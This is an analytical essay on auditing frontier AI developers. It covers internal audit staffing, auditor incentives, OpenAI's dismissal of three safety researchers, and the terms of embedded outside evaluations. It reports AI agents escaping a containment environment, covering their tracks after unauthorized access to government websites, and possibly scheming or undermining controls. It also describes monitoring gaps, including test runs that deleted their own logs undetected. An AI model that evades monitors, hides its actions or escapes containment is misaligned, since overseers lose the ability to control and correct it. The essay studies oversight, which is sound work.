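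None of these audits is enough alone. An audit of a model won't show whether a thief could copy it. An audit of the monitoring shows whether staff would notice someone bypassing the safeguards, but not how often people succeed. Governance audits can be the most misleading, because a company may have excellent paperwork and poor controls. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it failed to patch known software weaknesses that attackers then used.

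A new audit function with two or three staff should probably start with the systems around the models, such as logging and access controls. Outside evaluators already test the models themselves, and an experienced IT auditor can learn to test these systems without years of AI research. The team could also do quick governance checks, such as comparing the company's list of commitments with its list of publications, which would take an afternoon. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an outside watchdog, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the Midas Project is right, a check like this could have let the board learn of the omission before the press did.

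### Staffing the function

The developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do everything, or employ a head of internal audit who brings in specialists when needed. Its own auditors know the company and can look at secret material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders may not believe them. An outside firm is easier to believe and quicker to set up. But it would need a lot of sensitive information, and if it also sells consulting, it would have the same conflict of interest as the accounting firms.

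Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement. The head of internal audit could restrict the most sensitive evidence to a few employees, while specialists test the rest. The main drawback is confusion over who owns a finding and who makes sure the fault gets fixed. A developer can also change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did. Monzo began with outside auditors, then shared the work, and by 2024 had moved most of it in-house.

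Finding qualified people is harder. People who can judge a test for dangerous abilities have often built such tests, perhaps at the same company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and outside auditors, in either direction. This is sound in principle, but in such a small field it would exclude people who are hard to replace. Of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, one had come from Anthropic and another had helped to found Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. The third had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute between two spells at OpenAI.

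For an internal auditor, a narrower rule would do less damage. An engineer who joins the audit team would not audit her own safeguards while they remain in use, the same rule that applies to a monitor who designed a control. That might be only a year at a company that keeps replacing its models.

### Timing and access

In most industries, internal auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year. Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. About three new models would therefore appear between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or 40% to 50% of the time between releases.

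Auditing everything every quarter would take safety engineers away from their work and wear out the staff who have to answer auditors' questions, a problem Schuett calls "assurance fatigue". A better plan is to examine governance once a year, run automated tests of monitoring continuously, and keep some auditors free for a rapid review after an incident. The automated tests need their own checks, because a broken test that always passes gives the same result as a working test of a safe system.

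Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should carry conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an internal auditor could limit a finding that monitoring works to a named model on named computers. A manager who later puts a different model on those computers can't rely on the old finding.

Auditors also need to interview staff, read incident records and look at logs and code, because policies and organisation charts show only what should happen, and internal reports show only what managers believe is happening. Access to logs and code carries the greatest risk of a leak. The company can reduce that risk by giving different auditors different levels of access, keeping some material in a secure room, or ending access when the audit ends. But the auditor should choose which logs to open, for the same reason that the cash-transfer monitor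 needed the live database and not an extract.

### Shares and the pressure to release

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which gives an auditor a financial interest in the company's success. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing public offerings that are likely to be among the largest ever, and safety rules could hurt profits if they slow the release of new models. An audit finding that delays a release could also hurt profits.

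Suppose an auditor holds $2 million in shares in the developer and expects that reporting a fault would delay a release and take 5% off their value. Reporting it would cost her $100,000, although nobody has threatened her or asked her to keep quiet.

Shares could also make her more careful, because a disaster would cost her far more than a delay, but only the delay is certain. If reporting a hidden fault would cut the value of her $2 million in shares by 5%, and the fault has a 2% chance of wiping them out, staying silent leaves her $60,000 better off on average, though it may be terrible for everyone else.

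The simplest remedy is to pay auditors in cash, with no bonus linked to release dates or the share price. A recruit from elsewhere in the company should sell her shares or exchange them for a fixed sum before starting. The pay has to be generous, or the best candidates will take jobs that offer shares. The company shouldn't rely on finding people as willing to give up money as Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and said he had given up equity so that he could criticise his former employer.

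### What the law requires and protects

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, to which many frontier developers have committed, gives the board a reason to set up internal audit. Gomez and colleagues explain that Commitment 8 requires a developer to decide and document who is responsible for assessing whether it manages systemic risks properly. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The Code lets the developer decide who does the work and how to organise them, so its audit function could be strong or weak.

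In September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump that included working with "independent auditors". An internal auditor can cite a voluntary promise when pressing managers to keep it, but the promise offers little help if managers break it.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, includes whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An auditor should therefore check whether her position qualifies before relying on the law. Specialists who work for an outside firm have even more reason to check. The developer can reduce this doubt by promising equivalent protection in its contracts with employees and specialists.

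OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Even a stronger law may do little for an auditor who has already lost her job. For example, the US inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed in 2025 won their legal argument but did not get their posts back.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

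On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had done work similar to an internal auditor's when they helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, though none of the three held that role. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Like an embedded monitor, he knew the company from the inside and had to help outsiders understand it.

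The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September a technology news site, The Information, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. This matters to safety researchers because many models write out their reasoning as they work, and staff can check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had used such records to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

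Some weeks later, OpenAI began to look for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to disappear. A week later, according to the investigation, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

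#### The company's account

OpenAI told AFP that the three safety researchers it had fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On 9 October its research leaders added that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", which the researchers had published the day before. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private.

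OpenAI has given few details about the dismissals. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the messaging app Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

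#### The researchers' account

The three deny leaking anything. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, and that "nothing was put in writing". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI told him in his final call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets.

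Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, explains that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

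The letter also concedes that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says he tried to follow them as they stood at the time. He had also argued inside the company that METR wasn't getting enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property.

#### How far outsiders can judge the case

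OpenAI had a legitimate secret to protect. Anthropic also excludes model designs from what its staff may share with METR. Disappearing messages make matters worse for everyone, because they destroy the record that might have cleared the sender. They are a poor choice for someone who handles evidence, though Korbak may well be right that they are normal security practice in Silicon Valley.

The three had criticised AI developers openly. In September Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad he could say so. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development, so if the company objected only to criticism, it could have dismissed many others. This is only mild evidence for OpenAI's account, because the three were more prominent than most signatories.

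OpenAI's silence about the details is not evidence for either side, because it would make sense if the breach were embarrassing to the researchers, if it involved secrets, or if there were no serious breach. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while OpenAI's staff did not comment. Neither group is a good guide, because the outsiders hadn't seen the evidence and the staff could have put their jobs at risk by speaking.

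OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

A developer could make such disputes easier to judge. Before an investigation starts, it should write down what staff may tell outside investigators and give them a channel that keeps a record of their messages. If it dismisses someone who does audit work, it should give that person the reasons in writing. When the evidence is too secret to publish, a board committee could examine it with a lawyer who doesn't work for management, then state publicly whether the evidence supports the dismissal. Because this review takes time, the company could suspend the person's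 access to secrets in the meantime.

Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral source, but a confidential survey could easily test the claim, and OpenAI's board has good reason to run one.

#### Events since the dismissals

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside assessors and later reported a pilot in which researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked inside the company. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that the dismissals exposed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

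*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had written to Altman. They asked him to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on the company's models until independent oversight exists.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These are allegations, and OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards. If the case goes ahead, the court may see what safety staff told managers before the attack and how the managers responded, which a company with a good internal audit function would already have on record.

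### A gap in monitoring before a model's internal launch

Suppose an AI developer plans to let its engineers start using a new model as a coding agent in three weeks. Company policy requires monitoring software to screen every run, meaning every task the agent carries out. Managers expect 5,000 runs a day.

The internal auditor doesn't have time for a six-week review, so she tests only the monitoring. She starts 50 harmless runs, each doing something the software should flag, such as opening a file it doesn't need. Forty-six raise an alarm. The other four all ran on the computers that handle overnight jobs. She starts 20 more runs there, and none raises an alarm. If about 8% of runs use the overnight computers, the company would leave 400 a day unwatched.

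That afternoon she sends the head of monitoring a warning that states the fault, the policy it breaches, the estimate of 400 runs and the launch date. She copies in the risk team, which is about to advise on the launch and believes the monitoring is complete. If the head of monitoring doesn't answer within three working days, the warning goes to the executive in charge of the launch. After another five working days, it goes to the board's audit committee, which would still have seven working days to act.

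The head of monitoring replies the next day that his engineers need four weeks to connect the overnight computers. The executive now has three options. He could delay the whole launch by a week, launch on time but keep the agent off the overnight computers until they are connected, or launch everywhere and accept 2,800 unmonitored runs on those computers over the week.

The risk team tells him that launching everywhere would breach the policy, so he would need the audit committee's permission. He decides to keep the agent off the overnight computers. The auditor records the decision and the reason for it, but takes no part in making it.

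If he had ignored the policy and launched everywhere, she would have gone straight to the committee. If the committee had done nothing, she might have had to go to the authorities, and at that point it would have mattered whether SB 53 covered her.

Four weeks after the warning, the engineers report that they have connected the overnight computers. The auditor didn't design the repair, so she could test it herself, but she might look only for the fault she already knows about. The head of internal audit therefore asks a colleague and an outside specialist to test it.

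Tests are much cheaper here than visits to payment sites, so they start 300 runs. If all 300 raise an alarm, they can rule out a failure rate above about 1%. With 400 runs a day, a 1% failure rate would still let four through.

The calculation also assumes that dangerous runs look like the tests, but they may not. In October 2026 the firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites without permission. The specialist therefore makes some of the test runs try to delete their own logs, and doesn't tell the engineers which ones.

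Two of these runs go unnoticed. The colleague reopens the original warning under its original date, and the overnight computers stay off limits for another nine days while the engineers copy the logs to a place the agent can't reach. New tests then find no faults. The auditors' report to the committee covers both faults and names the computers they tested. When the company buys more computers in the spring, someone has to repeat the tests on the new machines before the agent uses them.

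## Agreeing terms for outside evaluators who work inside AI developers

An AI developer's internal auditors can tell its board where the monitoring fails, but the public still has to rely on the company's account. In an embedded assessment, a developer gives outside evaluators access to its internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices, and the evaluators publish at least some of what they find. The developer and the evaluators have to agree beforehand what the developer may withhold and who has final say over the report.

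Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested AI models remotely. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4, but Charnock and colleagues point out that most outside evaluators of such models worked through an external connection. These evaluators could not examine the systems around a model.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, looking for ways to get past it. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems and report that it uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses.

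The exercise was closer to an early warning than an audit, because one person who tests part of a system for three weeks can prove that it has weaknesses but can't show that the rest is sound. Anthropic could act on the findings even if nobody outside the company read them.

METR's *Featured Research* lists the exercise among its partnerships with developers. It says METR does not accept compensation for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

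At about the same time, METR was also preparing a broader report on several developers, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company shared its most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information with METR. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report itself.

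### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment to become public was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August.

The investigation covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI set. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The evaluators could therefore describe what the agents had done, but not judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

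They originally had two days. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back for another two. When they noted that the data were incomplete, it invited them a third time and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

The extra visits let the evaluators correct at least one mistake. They had taken PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was a name, usually that of an agent heavily involved in organising the others. If they had left after two days, they might have published the wrong account.

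By the end, the three evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. To read every transcript in the six days, each evaluator would have had to get through about 72 very long ones a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that these agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Charnock and colleagues add that the evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data.

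OpenAI paid no fee, but METR accepted free use of its models, which it valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR and Redwood's public report, but it agreed at the outset that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work. They also agreed with OpenAI on wording to show where it had removed something. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the evaluators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they noted.

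The evaluators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. METR acknowledges that this concern affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, and that the evaluators changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

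### A private report on OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood had already started another assessment at OpenAI, though it became public only in October. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building.

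The evaluators found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden many of an agent's actions from the monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted.

OpenAI told the evaluators, METR and Redwood, that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the fixes. It is reasonable to delay publication until a developer has fixed a weakness, since a description could help someone exploit it. But the evaluators or another outside party should then test the fix. Otherwise, readers learn only that the developer considers the problem solved.

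This arrangement seems to have worked well as advice, since OpenAI got detailed warnings while it was expanding the system and says they helped. It was a weak audit because outsiders could not see the evidence or the gaps in it.

### Promises of access and the dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that he considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access". He made this promise voluntarily, whereas nuclear plants must give resident inspectors access.

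Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", meaning the developer would not have the final say over the report. OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

But two unnamed people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

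Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and decisions about what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

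A developer that can approve a report can withhold it until it likes the wording. If the developer can only redact confidential information, its control depends on how the agreement defines that term. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside an AI company is non-public, so a company allowed to remove any non-public information could remove most of the report. The agreement should therefore list what the developer may remove, such as model designs or customers' names.

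The companies have secrets to protect, and they told evaluators they were worried that embedded staff could take information to rivals. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Evaluators also take precautions. METR (2026), for instance, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only some of its staff may see information at the strictest level.

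The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a training improvement that makes a model much more capable may be exactly what outsiders need to know about.

#### Anthropic's first embedded evaluator

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as the first embedded evaluator under its pledge. When Anthropic announced this in September, it had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report. Under the policy Anthropic described to Reuters, it would be able to approve Faculty's reports if Faculty counted as a new firm.

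A consultancy that evaluates an AI developer can also earn money from it in many other ways, much as accounting firms earned consulting fees from the companies they audited. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Accenture and Anthropic could make the evaluators' reports easier to trust by publishing what other business they do together, and by giving Faculty's evaluators no part in that business and no bonus from it.

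### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR returned to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic invited it in and shared test results for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the work began before Amodei's pledge and was separate from it.

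METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could share their broad conclusions about risk freely, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

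The table shows readers how much they are relying on METR's judgement. Much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, but it suits Anthropic's commercial interests, so Anthropic is poorly placed to judge it alone. A second evaluator with the same access could read the removed evidence and publish one sentence on whether it supports the conclusion, which would reveal almost nothing to a competitor.

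On the same day, METR showed that an evaluator can contradict its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, but evidently did not use that right to remove the disagreement.

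### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September.

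The table compares the terms. A dash means that the published accounts give no specific term.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What is happening inside models as they train? |
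| Duration | Four months, with six people | — | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended in early 2027 | — |
| Access | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring records | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | — | Researchers OpenAI has approved | — |
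| Attestation | Needed for findings that rest only on what staff said | — | — | — |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no public results on internal-only models | — |
| Main audience | The public, through two reports | — | The public, with an unredacted version for an OpenAI oversight committee | OpenAI's researchers |
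| Closer to | Audit | Audit | Audit, with some advice | Advice |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it deceives people or cheats on its tasks.

#### Which evaluators audit and which advise

Apollo's work resembles an audit because it starts with claims that could prove false. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas to examine, including whether training rewards models for undermining OpenAI's controls and whether models have tried to undermine them during internal use. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because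 it looks bad.

Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on stress tests of training meant to stop models from scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own). If OpenAI changed that training in response, Apollo may now be judging models that its own research helped to shape. This would be a self-review threat, though a milder one than if Apollo had designed the training. The simplest safeguard is to assign this work to team members who had no part in the earlier research.

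METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, which also suits an audit. The main weakness is the narrow scope. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". They also have a preliminary agreement on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests rather than repeat the company's conclusions about its models. Examining the tests could be as useful as testing a model directly, because a test that misses deception can make later safety decisions look sounder than they are. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises independent insights to both the company and the public.

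Goodfire will mostly advise OpenAI. Its staff will help monitor training, correct unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire plans to publish some findings, but its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire shouldn't later certify the models it helped to correct. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that could profit greatly from its host has an obvious reason to stay friendly, although Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence.

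OpenAI describes all four as independent assessors. Readers could easily take Goodfire's presence to mean that someone is auditing the training, so OpenAI should list it separately as an adviser.

#### Results on models that only OpenAI uses

Transluce's agreement doesn't allow it to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This would be a serious restriction after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models involved was internal. METR and Redwood could describe that model's behaviour in public, but under Transluce's terms such findings would go only to OpenAI and to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

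The committee's unredacted copy is still valuable because managers can't keep unwelcome evidence from the committee. If a member later claims not to have known about a weakness, the report will be evidence that they were told. However, the committee is part of the organisation being assessed, and outsiders would have to trust it to act.

### Talking to staff and confirming what they said

Attestation is OpenAI's formal confirmation of something evaluators learned from its employees. Apollo can't publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

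This rule is sensible because an engineer may misremember, guess about another team's work, or make a joke that looks alarming in print. It may also make staff more willing to talk, since a casual remark won't appear in a report on its own. But the company whose conduct is in question decides whether to confirm the evidence, and asking it to do so may reveal who talked.

Suppose an engineer who isn't on the list of approved contacts mentions to an evaluator at lunch that monitoring failed for two days in May. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when unapproved employees approach Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Under a rule like this, asking permission to continue would identify the engineer to managers, who could then blame them.

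She could instead request the monitoring logs for all of May, without mentioning the engineer. If the company runs 5,000 agent tasks a day and the logs show two days without monitoring, she can report 10,000 unmonitored tasks from the logs alone and no longer needs an attestation. She should also warn the company about the gap the day she finds it, in case the same fault is still present.

If the logs no longer exist, the evaluator will have to ask the company to confirm the monitoring failure. She should ask about the event itself rather than the conversation about it, for example, "Was monitoring off at any time in May?" The agreement should give the company a deadline to answer, say ten working days, and treat silence as a refusal. Otherwise the request could remain open until her assessment ends. If the company refuses or misses the deadline, her report can state that it declined to answer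 that question.

Even this leaves the engineer exposed if only three people knew about the failure. Staff may be especially wary after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. A promise not to try to identify evaluators' sources would help, if it made an exception for anyone who gives away a real trade secret.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers say the November agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

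Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation. In many cases, OpenAI approves each evaluator and the staff they may speak to. This reverses a safeguard available to regulators, who can approve the people a company appoints to inspect its work. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it is not a disinterested critic.

Some screening of evaluators' staff is necessary. Transluce's terms let OpenAI check proposed staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If OpenAI rejects someone, it should have to give one of these reasons in writing, and the evaluators should be able to publish the number of rejections without naming anyone.

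thezvi makes a more basic criticism, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the main purpose Amodei gave for embedded evaluators. An evaluator could find a model well behaved without learning that managers had skipped two of the approvals their own policy required.

The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed also objected. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given what Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer. He was in dispute with the company when he wrote this, but Transluce confirms his main point, stating that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*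 (2026) had called for "employee-equivalent access" in September, but the group accepted less.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

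These replies are a fair defence of a first attempt. thezvi, who is critical of the terms, is glad the assessments are happening at all and considers the evaluators credible. The evaluators also asked for some of the safeguards, such as the right to explain their limits. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI agreed to less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier. OpenAI could answer that criticism by giving dates for the wider access.

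### Testing the terms against outside proposals

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models.

OpenAI's agreements cover alignment thoroughly. Apollo will examine part of the monitoring, and METR may examine more later. None of the four announced assessments focuses on agents' permissions, even though the Hugging Face attack began with agents escaping an environment meant to contain them.

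The recommendations also differ from the November terms in several practical ways. Charnock and colleagues want:

- access equal to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, with a specific reason whenever the developer refuses a request;
- continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter;
- a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether any redaction affects the conclusions;
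- a senior employee who is accountable for the response, and a published plan for acting on the recommendations.

OpenAI comes closest to giving outside evaluators editorial control. Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their work, which METR and Redwood could not do after the summer monitoring review. Transluce also has editorial control of its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions and the ban on results from internal-only models.

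Transluce can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This gives OpenAI some reason to grant reasonable requests, because a long list of refusals would be embarrassing.

The agreements differ most from the recommendations in how they handle continuity. A six-week assessment covers less than half the usual time between major releases, so a model could pass Transluce's assessment and change substantially afterwards. Continuous assessment would solve this, but evaluators who stayed for years would also become familiar with the staff, and would need the rotation and outside readers that suit other embedded monitors.

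The terms for escalating disagreements look better. Transluce takes them to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can go directly to the committee if that fails. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for serious concerns the company has failed to address. A step outside the company would matter if the committee agreed with management but the evaluators still believed there was a danger.

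#### The conditions evaluators set themselves

In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters summarises the demands as independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The November agreements partly meet the first demand and only modestly meet the second. Transluce's published terms offer no specific protection against retaliation, and OpenAI could retaliate simply by letting a pilot end. OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, but the two have not finalised the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while hoping for a second assessment. They could remove much of this pressure by signing the follow-up agreement before Transluce submits its findings.

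The AI Evaluator Forum has outlined minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments and publishes a standard called AEF-1. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare terms across developers without piecing them together from announcements. An evaluator can still accept poor terms under a disclosure standard, but those terms are harder to hide.

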